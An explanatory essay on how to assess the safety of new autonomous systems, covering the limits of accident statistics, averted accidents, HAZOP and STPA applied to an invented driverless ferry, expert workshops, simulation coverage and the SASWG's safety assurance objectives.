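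The critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain. Suppose a driver with worn tyres brakes slightly late on a wet bend that badly needs resurfacing. The tyres and the road both contributed, but the late braking came last, so the survey might well assign the critical reason to the driver. NHTSA said the critical reason was not meant to identify the cause of the crash or assign fault.

The 2% for vehicles is also doubtful, because the researchers mostly looked at the vehicles from outside, so they found problems with tyres and brakes but could easily have missed faults inside. Even so, a witness told Maine's legislature that no data showed vehicle inspections made roads safer, and cited the survey as showing that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%.

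In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation would prevent. Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 crashes and sorted how drivers contributed to each into five categories: perceiving, predicting, deciding, controlling the car, and being incapacitated by drink, illness or sleep. They then imagined every car drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks as people.

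Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes due only to poor perception and another 10% involving an incapacitated driver, or about a third in total. The rest might still happen unless designers made the cars prioritize safety over speed and convenience, since decisions such as speeding contributed to about 40% of crashes. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings thought even a third was too high an estimate, according to Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe*.

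Waymo's taxis have since had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Kusano and colleagues' comparison, a much larger reduction than the one-third IIHS estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because IIHS imagined replacing every car in the country and counted many less serious crashes. Still, better eyesight and sobriety alone can't easily explain an 85% reduction. Waymo's taxis probably also take fewer risks than people, which IIHS said autonomous cars would have to do to prevent more than a third of crashes.

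Waymo's figure also includes any crashes its taxis had that a human driver would have avoided. A replay of human crashes leaves these out. The British transport research company TRL faced this problem in *Automated Driving Systems Understanding Future Collision Patterns*. It estimated how many collisions highly automated vehicles might avoid, but it could not identify the situations most dangerous for those vehicles. It called for data from roads where automated and ordinary vehicles mix, partly to find "new" types of collision.

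### The accidents that drivers avert

An averted accident is a failure that a person caught and corrected, leaving no accident report. An invented example shows how much difference averted accidents can make.

Suppose cars with human drivers make a million trips. On 1,000 of them, the equipment develops a dangerous fault, such as brakes that respond late. Drivers cope with 999 of these faults, and the other one causes an accident. Drivers' mistakes cause nine more accidents. The accident file therefore contains ten accidents, 90% of them due to human error.

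An engineer who replayed those ten accidents with a car that never made a driving mistake would expect to prevent at least nine. But if the driverless car caught only 95% of equipment faults, it would miss 50 of the 1,000 and have 50 accidents, five times as many as the human drivers had. It would have to catch 99% to match their ten.

The calculation for either kind of car is:

*accidents = faults × share missed + accidents from driving errors*

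An accident file records the two results of this calculation, but not how many faults occurred. Every row of the next table has the same accident file, with one accident from a fault and nine from driving errors.

| Faults in a million trips | Faults that drivers catch | Accidents with drivers | Accidents without drivers, if the car catches 95% | Share the car must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
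| 100 | 99 | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 50 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 10 | 500 | 99.9% |

Someone with only the accident file couldn't tell whether removing the drivers would halve the number of accidents or multiply it by 50.

The example assumes that every missed fault causes an accident, which may overstate the drivers' value. If only one missed fault in ten caused an accident, drivers who let ten of 1,000 faults through would still have one accident from a fault, and the file would look the same. The driverless car would miss 50 faults and have only five accidents, half the drivers' total. To count averted accidents, we need to know both how often people step in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

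Drivers also prevent accidents when nothing has failed. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, collected common mistakes in arguments that an autonomous system is safe. In an excerpt, *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, they imagine an emergency braking system that works poorly when there is an obstacle on a tight curve. People usually slow down for tight curves, so the weakness hardly ever matters and may never appear in the data. A driverless car that took those curves as fast as its tyres allowed would depend on the braking system where it works poorly, even though the system had seemed reliable for years.

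This is worse than a caught fault because even a good register of near misses won't record that the driver slowed down from habit and nothing happened. More broadly, the excerpt concludes that a company can't show its car is safe by testing it only in situations where people often crash. The car might handle all of those perfectly and still fail in ordinary situations that people get through every day.

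Another excerpt, *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, covers faults in cars already on sale. Some have accelerated without a command, braked late, lost their headlights or reported the opposite of their true direction of travel. Koopman and colleagues argue that designers should treat all of these as realistic faults in a driverless car, since they have already happened. A challenge list therefore needs an item on mechanical and electrical faults that a driver used to handle, as well as items on the new software.

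### What pilots do on ordinary flights

Aviation has a figure similar to the 94%. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), working with NASA, note in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this to justify giving pilots a much smaller role. They object that the industry collects a lot of data on rare failures and very little on what people do to make ordinary flights go well. Design decisions therefore rest on a small, unrepresentative sample.

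A former NTSB chair, Christopher Hart, gives an example of how little the accident record can settle. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), Hart wrote that no investigation had found automation failure to be the cause of an American commercial aviation accident, setting aside the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Hart put down to poor design. In a note, Hart added that nobody knows how many automation failures pilots noticed in time. Automation that never failed would produce this record, but so would automation that failed often and had good pilots watching it. (Hart had worked as a consultant to Uber when it was preparing to resume road tests.)

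Some of the pilots' work is visible in accidents that they kept from being worse. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied 14 such accidents for the US aviation regulator.

The first case is United Airlines Flight 232, which lost its tail engine over the American Midwest in July 1989. Debris from the engine disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew found they could steer a little by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power, and they reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up and burned on landing, but 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. When qualified pilots later tried the same thing in a simulator, they couldn't control the aircraft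 with any precision, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could train for it.

A replay study could use this accident as Wróbel and colleagues used the fire on the *Charlotte Maersk*. Without the crew, the engine would still have failed, and everyone would probably have died. But Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews had prevented something worse, so these accidents can't show how often crews succeed. The same report compares five accidents in which aircraft lost power from both engines, with very different outcomes, partly because of what the crews did.

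Interviews give some idea of what happens on flights that end normally. Sarter and colleagues cite a study by Kiernan and colleagues, who interviewed airline pilots. One pilot looked more carefully at the fuel before flying to Miami in August, because thunderstorms might close in on the airport. Another listened to the flight attendants' calls and learned early that a passenger was ill, so a diversion would not come as a surprise. If a storm had delayed the first flight, it would have had enough fuel to wait, and there would have been no incident to report.

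A designer could automate the fuel decision fairly easily, and the system might make it better than a pilot could. The second example is harder to automate because the pilot was picking up information that nobody had sent to the cockpit. The designer would not learn from any accident report that picking up this information was part of the job.

### When automation catches what people miss

Supporters of automation can reply that machines will catch some of what people miss. The driverless car in the example had to match human drivers at what they do best, and its only advantage was that it made no driving errors. A real one might also detect a failing brake before the trip begins, or react to another driver's mistake faster than a person could.

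There is good evidence that automation can prevent accidents that a human driver would not. At Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg if Uber had left it on. Waymo's low injury rate is stronger evidence because it reflects both the accidents its taxis avert and those they cause. If removing the driver had allowed many more equipment faults to cause accidents, the taxis would have had many more injuries. On the roads where those taxis operate, the accidents prevented by automation have more than offset those a driver would have prevented.

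That result doesn't carry over to a crewless ship. A taxi with a fault can usually stop within seconds, and a technician can reach it within the hour, but a ship in mid-ocean may be days from help. The *Charlotte Maersk* needed extra firefighters aboard for 13 days after its crew had got the fire under control.

The reply is more convincing when the machine helps a person instead of replacing one. Suppose the drivers in the example stay, and an automatic system catches 95% of the faults they miss and prevents six of the nine accidents caused by their driving errors. Accidents fall from ten to about three. But if the drivers grow complacent and catch only 80% of faults themselves, they will leave 200 for the system, which will miss ten. That brings the total to 13 accidents, three more than with no automatic system.

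To settle the matter for a particular system, engineers would need four numbers: how often dangerous faults and situations arise in ordinary use, what share of them people handle, what share the machine handles, and how many accidents the machine causes by itself. The first two require records of uneventful trips. *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* (Holbrook, 2021) describes data on what operators do right as largely unused.

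Engineers can measure the share of faults the machine catches by creating faults on purpose in a test vehicle. If it has to catch 99% to break even, it must catch about 300 in a row before they can be 95% confident that it does. For 99.9%, it would need to catch about 3,000. Deliberate testing is much quicker than waiting for faults to occur naturally, since 300 faults would take about 300,000 trips at the rate in the example. But the test faults have to resemble real ones, and engineers can only create faults they have thought of.

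Shipping companies could start collecting the first two numbers now by recording each fault that arises on ordinary crewed voyages, what the crew did about it, and what would probably have happened otherwise. A few years of such records would give the designers of a crewless ship a long list of crew tasks to reassign. The records would not cover faults in equipment that only a crewless ship needs, such as the link that lets people on shore take control.

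## Hazard analysis, expert judgement and simulation before a system is in service

Engineers can study how a crewless ship's control link to shore might fail without waiting for an accident, by searching the design for hazards, questioning experts or simulating the ship. But all three methods require predicting how the new system will work, including what people will do around it.

### Studying work that nobody does yet

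In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) asked whether controllers could do this job, which didn't exist anywhere. They argued that the change was too radical for conclusions about existing work to apply. For example, a controller who is good at spotting conflicts between aircraft she directs might be much worse at it when she isn't directing them.

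Waiting for the real system would have produced more reliable findings, but too late to influence the design much. Dekker and Woods instead invented "future incidents" and gave them to experts. In one study, four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher read mock pages from future handbooks and gathered round a drawing of a future radar screen. In the incident they were given, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after reporting the start of a climb.

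The controllers considered taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, but that would have overloaded them. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would also have overloaded the controllers with messages. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft might have brought those into conflict with the ones behind. The controllers couldn't give a useful warning either, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. They agreed on none of these options and left the problem to the pilots.

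Dekker and Woods concluded that the job puts controllers in a double bind. If they step in early, they have little evidence to justify it and too many aircraft to handle, but if they wait for evidence, they run out of time. An automatic alarm doesn't help much, because its designers must still choose whether it sounds early or late.

One small group can't show how often controllers would fail, and people usually do badly in a role they have just learned. But practice would probably help only a little, because the dilemma comes from how the planners arranged the job. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems grow because they couldn't tell how intervening would interfere with the automatic correction. Someone on shore who supervises several crewless ferries could face the same dilemma.

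A weakness of the method is that researchers choose the incidents. Dekker and Woods used radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure because these could happen under any system of air traffic control. Such incidents are realistic, but they make the study less likely to reveal failures unique to the new technology.

### HAZOP on a driverless ferry

A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before the harm occurs. Suppose a city wants a driverless ferry to carry passengers 100 metres across a river. They board, the gate closes, and the ferry undocks, crosses and docks again. One supervisor on shore watches several such ferries by video and can override any of them. (The example is invented, but the route resembles one in Turku, Finland, that Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues (2019) analysed in *A systemic hazard analysis and management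 process for the concept design phase*.)

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1960s. An experienced facilitator leads a group of specialists through these steps:

1. Divide the system into parts or functions and agree what each should do.
2. Apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each function, to produce possible deviations from the design.
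3. Work out what could cause each deviation and what harm could follow.
4. List the existing safeguards and recommend others where they look too weak.

Here is what a team might write about one function, sending live video to the supervisor.

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | No video arrives | The supervisor notices and stops the ferry |
| Less | The picture is too coarse | The supervisor overlooks a swimmer |
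| Late | The video is eight seconds old | The supervisor sees clear water where there is now a kayak |
| Other than | The video comes from another ferry | The supervisor gives a sensible order to the wrong ferry |

The "late" row contains a hazard that no report on a crewed ferry would include, because a skipper on board sees the water directly. The ferry stops for a kayak, but the supervisor sees empty water on the delayed video, assumes a false alarm and orders the ferry to continue. A short delay is more dangerous here than a complete loss of video, because the supervisor would notice the loss. The team could recommend that the ferry reject any override based on outdated video.

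### STPA on the same ferry

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents in which nothing breaks. As Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, software often does exactly what its developers intended, and the intended behaviour turns out to be unsafe. STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. The analysis has four steps:

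1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as passengers being unable to leave a burning ferry.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, look for circumstances in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong length of time would be unsafe.
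4. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

The ferry's navigation software has a command to hold position when something blocks the way.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The ferry runs into a kayak |
| Given | The ferry stops in the path of a larger vessel |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The ferry stops too late to avoid a swimmer |
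| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The ferry stays in mid-river while a fire spreads |

To explain the last row, the team might imagine that a battery catches fire. The detector sounds an alarm, and several kayakers paddle over to help. The software detects kayaks in the way and holds position, so the passengers can't get off, even though the detector and the software have both worked as designed. On a crewed ferry, the skipper would head for the pier, shouting at the kayakers to move, so an accident report might describe the fire but not kayakers trapping the ferry. The designers could connect the fire alarm to the navigation software, fit a loudspeaker, and decide in advance how close to a kayak a burning ferry may go.

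A HAZOP team might think of this too, but the method would help them less. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that HAZOP is a search for departures from the intended design and assumes that the design itself is safe.

HAZOP and STPA both need a design to analyse. The HAZOP standard calls for an accurate and complete description of it. STPA can in principle start from less, but Heikkilä and colleagues found it very difficult to draw the control structure without a detailed description. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, likewise say that the main barrier to designing safety in from the start is the weakness of existing tools at the concept stage.

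Following the steps doesn't guarantee a specific answer either. For the Turku ferries, Valdez Banda and colleagues used an extended version of STPA to identify 15 hazards and 73 safety controls. One of the hazards is "AI software failure", and its controls include robust system design and thorough planning and testing. To find a fault like the one at Tempe, which erased a pedestrian's past positions, an analyst would have to break "AI software failure" down into the separate jobs the software does.

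### How well the methods do

Researchers have compared hazard analysis methods with each other more often than with what later went wrong. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups, who analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students used STPA and two older methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) considers how each part might fail. The students found all three about equally easy to use. With STPA, they identified more distinct software safety requirements but took longer. Students are not experienced analysts, though, and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily include the most important ones.

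Experienced analysts have found smaller differences. Heikkilä and colleagues had three researchers apply STPA and two apply HAZOP to driverless container carriers that share a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar hazards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues also got similar results from STPA and FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, however, favours STPA over functional hazard analysis.

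Leveson objects that published comparisons of STPA with HAZOP often match HAZOP experts against STPA beginners and use very simple examples, which could hide a real advantage of STPA. But Heikkilä and colleagues also note that the official STPA handbook claims, without direct references, that STPA has always found everything rival methods found and more. For now, the evidence doesn't justify relying on either method alone.

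Using two separate teams has another benefit, because their overlap gives a rough idea of what both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next:

*estimated total = hazards found by A × hazards found by B ÷ hazards found by both*

If team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are missing. With only 12 in common, the estimate would be 100, of which they would have found 58. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same accident reports, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

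The best test of a hazard analysis is whether it anticipated accidents that happened later. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where a qualified, experienced team carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. Others reviewed the results for gaps. The analysis still missed the need to shut off one gas supply when a particular reactor tripped, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

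Such misses seem to be common among plants that have had serious accidents. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, summarises a review of 21 major accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent failing was that the plant's hazard analysis hadn't identified a credible cause. The review leaves out plants that had no accident because their analysts found the danger and removed it, so we can't calculate from these 21 cases how often hazard analysis works.

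MacGregor also compared HAZOP with a rival method at three oil and gas sites. At the two simpler sites, the HAZOP teams listed 58 and 67 distinct causes of trouble, against 93 and 119 for the rival method. MacGregor promotes the rival method, so the comparison deserves some caution. At the first site, the HAZOP team found five causes that only operating or maintenance staff knew about and that nobody could have worked out from the drawings. Whichever method is better, a team analysing a driverless ferry should therefore include people who run ordinary ferries, even though their jobs will change.

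No method can easily correct a false belief that everyone on the team shares. Before a Shell reactor exploded at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014, its designers and operators all believed that a chemical used to warm it couldn't react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. According to Leveson, similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants, so records of them could have corrected the belief.

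Engineers can also have a language model draft the deviations for a HAZOP or the unsafe commands for STPA. Testing the model on a famous accident can overstate how well this works, because the accident report may have been in its training data. The fertiliser plant's team had no such report to draw on, because the fire hadn't happened yet. A fair test would use private designs or accidents from after the model's training ended, and would count the false hazards as well as the real ones. Even a model that passed might be biased towards the kinds of accident that people have written about most.

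### What experts think of

Crawley (2018) argues in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that HAZOP is limited only by the imagination and creativity of its users. Organisers of expert workshops try to overcome that limit by bringing in people from different fields. In March 2019, 47 experts from Europe, Asia, Australia and the United States met in Trondheim for the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety. Universities in Norway and California had organised it after a discussion about whether autonomous ships have the same safety problems as cars and aircraft. The SASWG had based its challenge list on a similar hope that people from different fields would together foresee more problems.

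Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. Participation was by invitation. Before the meeting, the organisers sent everyone a paper on five topics: how software, hardware and people interact, methods of assessment, cyber security, law, and ethics. The first day was for lectures. On the second, four groups discussed questions the organisers had proposed, and each group later wrote a chapter.

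The experts concluded that existing methods were inadequate, that analysts lacked models combining hardware, software and people, and that learning systems were especially hard to check. They also warned that past software failures don't indicate future behaviour, so nobody can calculate how often software will fail. These are sensible priorities for researchers but too general to help a ferry designer. The six people round Dekker and Woods's radar drawing produced a more useful result because they had a specific problem to solve.

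The organisers' choices also limited what the workshop could find. A hazard outside the five topics could still come up, but nobody was assigned to look for it. The 47 experts' judgements also aren't independent if they attend the same conferences and read the same reports.

People tend to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This would lead experts to think first of famous accidents. For example, one lecturer at Trondheim based a warning about cyber security on a 2017 attack in which hackers put malicious software into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attack was a good example, since autonomous systems have controllers too, but an equally serious weakness that no hacker had yet exploited would have been harder to lecture about.

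Ferry studies give some idea of how much experts rely on past accidents. Valdez Banda and colleagues started from European casualty statistics, in which groundings, contacts and collisions make up about half the cases, and then consulted experts. *Hazards and Risks of Automated Passenger Ferry Operations in Norway* describes meetings with manufacturers, operators, researchers and the maritime authority that also drew on earlier incidents. Participants identified fire, collision or grounding, people falling overboard, evacuation, and sensor failure as the five areas of concern. Most of these would also be on a list for a crewed ferry.

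That isn't necessarily a failure of imagination, because passengers on a driverless ferry can still burn or drown. Past accidents are a good guide to these kinds of harm, but a much worse guide to causes such as delayed video. *Preliminary hazard analysis of a small harbor passenger ferry* (2019), which covers a driverless ferry planned for Trondheim, gives more weight to such causes. The main hazards it lists include software failures, communication failures and the kayaks in that channel.

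None of this measures how strongly famous accidents influence experts. Researchers could test this by asking two similar groups to list a new system's hazards, with only one group reading a well-known accident report first. If that group's lists were narrower, organisers should collect written suggestions before anyone hears a lecture.

### An invented medical system

The SASWG's invented medical-imaging system shows how much a worked example can add to a general topic. Alexander and colleagues assumed that its answers (treatment, an all-clear or another scan) come from a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Engineers train the network once and then leave it unchanged.

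Going through the three possible answers shows that none of them is always safe. A driverless car that is unsure can usually slow down, but the medical system can harm a patient by ordering treatment with serious side effects, by giving a false all-clear, or by delaying treatment with another scan. "Fail safely" is therefore useless advice here unless someone works out which mistake would harm each patient least.

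Alexander and colleagues also use the example to distinguish three ways hospital use can drift from the training data. In covariate shift the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a sharper scanner. In prior probability shift the mix of correct answers changes, perhaps because doctors start scanning healthy people as well as sick ones. In concept shift the correct answer for the same scan changes, for instance because a gentler treatment has made small tumours worth treating. Comparing new images with old ones might reveal the new scanner but wouldn't reveal the new treatment.

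A hospital might have a doctor check a sample of the system's answers, but Alexander and colleagues point out that this assumes the doctor is right. Suppose the system reads 100,000 scans a year and gets 100 wrong, and a doctor checks one in 50. The sample of 2,000 will contain about two of the system's mistakes. If the doctor wrongly disagrees with 1% of the correct answers, that adds about 20 disagreements, so most disagreements will be the doctor's mistakes. The hospital could instead track whether patients who got the all-clear later developed symptoms, but this takes longer and raises ethical questions.

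Alexander and colleagues suggest that if engineers can't show that such a simple system is safe, they may have little chance of showing that cars are. The system is simpler than a car in most ways, but a car can often stop when in doubt, so success with one doesn't depend entirely on success with the other.

The example can show only problems within the scope its inventors chose. They assumed that the network doesn't learn in service, so they had to discuss separately the danger of a network learning undesirable behaviour there. They also left out the software that prepares each image, though they noted that an attacker could use it to change the system's behaviour.

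### Simulation and situation coverage

A simulator can try many more combinations of events than a group of experts can discuss. Ali Mosleh, one of the Trondheim lecturers, recommended simulations in which chance events unfold over time. A computer could simulate a million of the ferry's crossings, introduce faults at random moments and record which sequences end in harm. This could reveal a dangerous combination that nobody had thought of.

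But the computer can only combine what the modeller has included. If the simulated kayakers always keep their distance, they will never surround the burning ferry. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so they couldn't show what would have happened if the radar had missed the pedestrian.

Data about the real world can have the same gaps. A modeller might fill a simulated harbour with traffic from the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their positions, but kayaks generally don't carry it. *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions* (2022) describes a structured survey for an autonomous ship that found items missing from such data. The survey ranked encounters with small vessels as the most critical because they are frequent and could have serious consequences.

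Situation coverage measures what share of the possible kinds of situation engineers have tested. Suppose the ferry's engineers distinguish five kinds of traffic, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three strengths of current and three levels of crowding on board. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 540 situations. If they have tested 486 of them, their coverage is 90%.

Then someone points out that the supervisor's video can be delayed. With two possible states for the video, there are 1,080 situations, and coverage falls to 45%, although the ferry and the tests haven't changed. The 90% was the share of only those situations on the engineers' original list. The burning ferry still isn't covered, because fire isn't one of the factors.

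Situation coverage is still better than counting simulated miles, because it shows engineers which combinations they have neglected. A million crossings in clear weather would add almost nothing to coverage. But a test counts towards coverage even if the simulated fog is unrealistic, and a common situation counts the same as a rare one. Alexander and colleagues mention other measures, such as the largest region of possible inputs that contains no test. They consider it unclear how to choose good measures and decide how much coverage is enough.

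Simulating many autonomous systems together is harder still. Alexander and colleagues discuss a central authority that would simulate every manufacturer's cars to find dangerous interactions. The authority would have to show that the simulation is realistic, keep up with every software update, and decide which manufacturer must change its car when two conflict.

### Long lists of unlikely hazards

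A reasonable objection to these methods is that they identify more hazards than anyone can deal with, most of which will never happen. The fertiliser plant's HAZOP produced 436 actions. In Turku, the experts could have narrowed down the proposed safety measures but judged all of them relevant. Heikkilä and colleagues add that neither HAZOP nor STPA offers guidance on which hazards to tackle first.

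A long list can bury its most important items, as the complaint says, and the plant's 436 actions show that it can also be incomplete. But many hazards that are each unlikely to cause an accident can together make one likely. If a ferry has 200 independent hazards, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an accident in its first five years, a manager who struck out every unlikely item would strike out all 200, even though the chance of at least one accident in that period is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

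Analysts can shorten the list without guessing at probabilities. STPA starts from losses that matter, whereas a HAZOP also finds deviations with no serious consequences, which a team can drop. MacGregor complains that HAZOP worksheets often repeat the same cause under several headings, and the team can merge these duplicates. It can then group hazards that share a remedy. For example, refusing overrides based on old video protects swimmers and rowing boats as well as kayaks.

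It also makes sense to consider how much time and money engineers would need to check or fix each item now. They could measure the video delay in an afternoon, and connecting the fire alarm to the navigation software costs little while the ferry is still being designed. Leveson warns that changing requirements late in development is extremely expensive. A fairly unlikely hazard with an inexpensive remedy may therefore deserve attention before a more likely one that nobody yet knows how to fix.

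Trials can later justify moving an item down the list, but only if they are long enough. If the video is never seriously late in 1,000 trial crossings, the engineers can be 95% confident that serious delays affect fewer than about 0.3% of crossings in similar conditions. A ferry that crosses 100 times a day could still have a serious delay every three or four days.

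## How to build and check a challenge list for a new system

Someone writing a challenge list for a new system has to combine accident reports, incident registers, replays, hazard analyses and simulations, because each misses things that another can reveal. They also have to keep track of which source each item came from. The SASWG has worked on general guidance of this kind since 2018, and its documents show how much a careful group can work out with little experience of the systems themselves.

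### From challenges to objectives

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the guidance that followed the SASWG's 2018 list, has had four editions. A challenge is a problem, such as a medical system receiving scans unlike those it was trained on, while an objective is a statement that a developer should be able to support with evidence. One objective is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", so the developer of the medical system would have to show what it does with such scans.

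The group's 2019 edition covered single computations, such as planning a route or classifying an image, partly because the group thought other people would find these easiest to comment on. Alexander and colleagues called that edition a draft for discussion. They said the objectives came from theory and nobody had yet used them in practice. They also said that meeting the objectives would be necessary for a convincing safety argument, but not enough. The 2020 edition added two higher levels, which cover how a system copes with mistakes by its parts and what the whole machine should and shouldn't do to its surroundings.

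Several projects then tried the objectives, and the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) published a third edition that drew on their experience. The group admitted that the objectives still rested much more on theory than on practice, and that it didn't yet consider them "proven through use". Some of the changes were small; for example, slightly rewording one objective let the group delete another.

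Another change shows how a general statement can accidentally leave systems out. In the 2020 edition, the objective about odd inputs referred to "training, test and verification data". The group meant it to apply to any learning system but was thinking of supervised learning, in which a program learns from a prepared set of examples. The wording doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

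In 2018, the SASWG adopted the principle that generalising a solution is rarely practical until engineers have found many special-case solutions. Alexander and colleagues had seen earlier initiatives sink into "a mire of complexity or vague generality". An engineer who has solved a problem once can't easily tell which parts of the solution depend on that particular machine, and each new case exposes an assumption they hadn't noticed making. Someone who has worked on cars and delivery robots may think "when in doubt, stop" is a general rule, but it fails for a fixed-wing drone, which can't stop, and for the medical system, which has no answer that is always safe.

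The group could still publish objectives for all autonomous systems a year later because it focused on what a safe system must achieve and let developers choose how. We can reasonably ask every developer to show what happens to odd inputs long before anyone has a method that works for all of them. The group also promised to say clearly when it was asking for something currently impossible. That is a good rule for any challenge list, since a developer could otherwise waste months looking for a standard solution that doesn't exist.

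### Checking a list against other lists

The SASWG checked its objectives against other people's thinking, because most of the systems the objectives cover had had hardly any accidents to check them against. For the level of the whole machine, it broke six existing frameworks into their main elements and matched these with its own four headings: specified behaviour, interacting items, people, and environment. Elements that fitted under none of the headings went into an extra column called "Not Addressed", which the group then inspected for anything important.

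| Framework | Written for | Elements that fitted nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety report | Road vehicles | None |
| NHTSA's twelve safety elements | Road vehicles | System safety, validation methods, data recording |
| HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company | Road vehicles | None |
| Uber's self-driving division | Road vehicles | Trustworthiness of the company |
| Assuring Autonomy International Programme | All autonomous systems | Gaining approval |
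| AI Safety Landscape | AI in general | Process assurance and certification, AI safety foundations |

Seven of the 36 elements ended up in the extra column, and the Safety Critical Systems Club gave a reason for accepting each. For example, the objectives for single computations already covered data recording, and getting a regulator's approval was out of scope. The group concluded that its headings had no significant gaps.

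The group set aside Uber's element because it considered a company's trustworthiness a much wider matter than the group's objectives, which leave staff competence and other organisational issues to the company's safety management system. This works if the company has such a system, but Uber's was badly incomplete when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and the objectives alone wouldn't have prompted anyone there to fix it. The check worked, because it put the element in the extra column, but readers of the objectives have to notice that somebody else must deal with it.

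None of the six frameworks had an element matching "interacting items", meaning things a machine has to work with that aren't part of it. For a delivery robot, these might include pedestrian signals, charging points and the supervisor's screen. According to the group, the other frameworks covered such things only implicitly, in their discussion of the machine. The group kept the heading because interacting items can greatly affect safety.

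The check can find only what another framework includes and yours lacks, so it misses any problem that every framework has overlooked. If the group had forgotten about interacting items, comparing its three remaining headings with the same six frameworks would not have revealed the gap.

The choice of frameworks matters for the same reason. Four of the six came from road vehicles, where companies have done much of the public testing, so the check was best at finding problems that occur on roads. Someone designing a crewless ship would not learn from any of those four that the ship may need to pick up survivors. Agreement among the four is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers probably knew the same accidents and read the same reports. The two more general frameworks have elements such as "defining required behaviour", which could match almost any list.

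A team could improve the check with little extra work by choosing frameworks from six different industries, including at least one where people do the job without automation. For example, a manual for ships' officers covers fires and survivors, even though it has no section on neural networks.

The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still aims to give practical guidance for any industry. In February 2024, the SASWG moved its comparisons with other frameworks out of later editions and into a separate document, because it had become confident in the objectives. It will keep an informal watch on new standards but doesn't intend to update the comparisons. It's understandable that the group didn't want to keep up with every new framework, but matching a list to a framework from 2017 shows only that the list includes what people had thought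 of by then, so the check becomes less useful as new kinds of failure appear.

### Prompts for developers and a code for crewless ships

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing and standards organisation. Developers who follow it write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard contains long lists of topics to consider, and developers can often respond to a topic by explaining why it doesn't apply. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) note in *The Safety of Autonomy* that Underwriters Laboratories meant the standard to be usable across industries.

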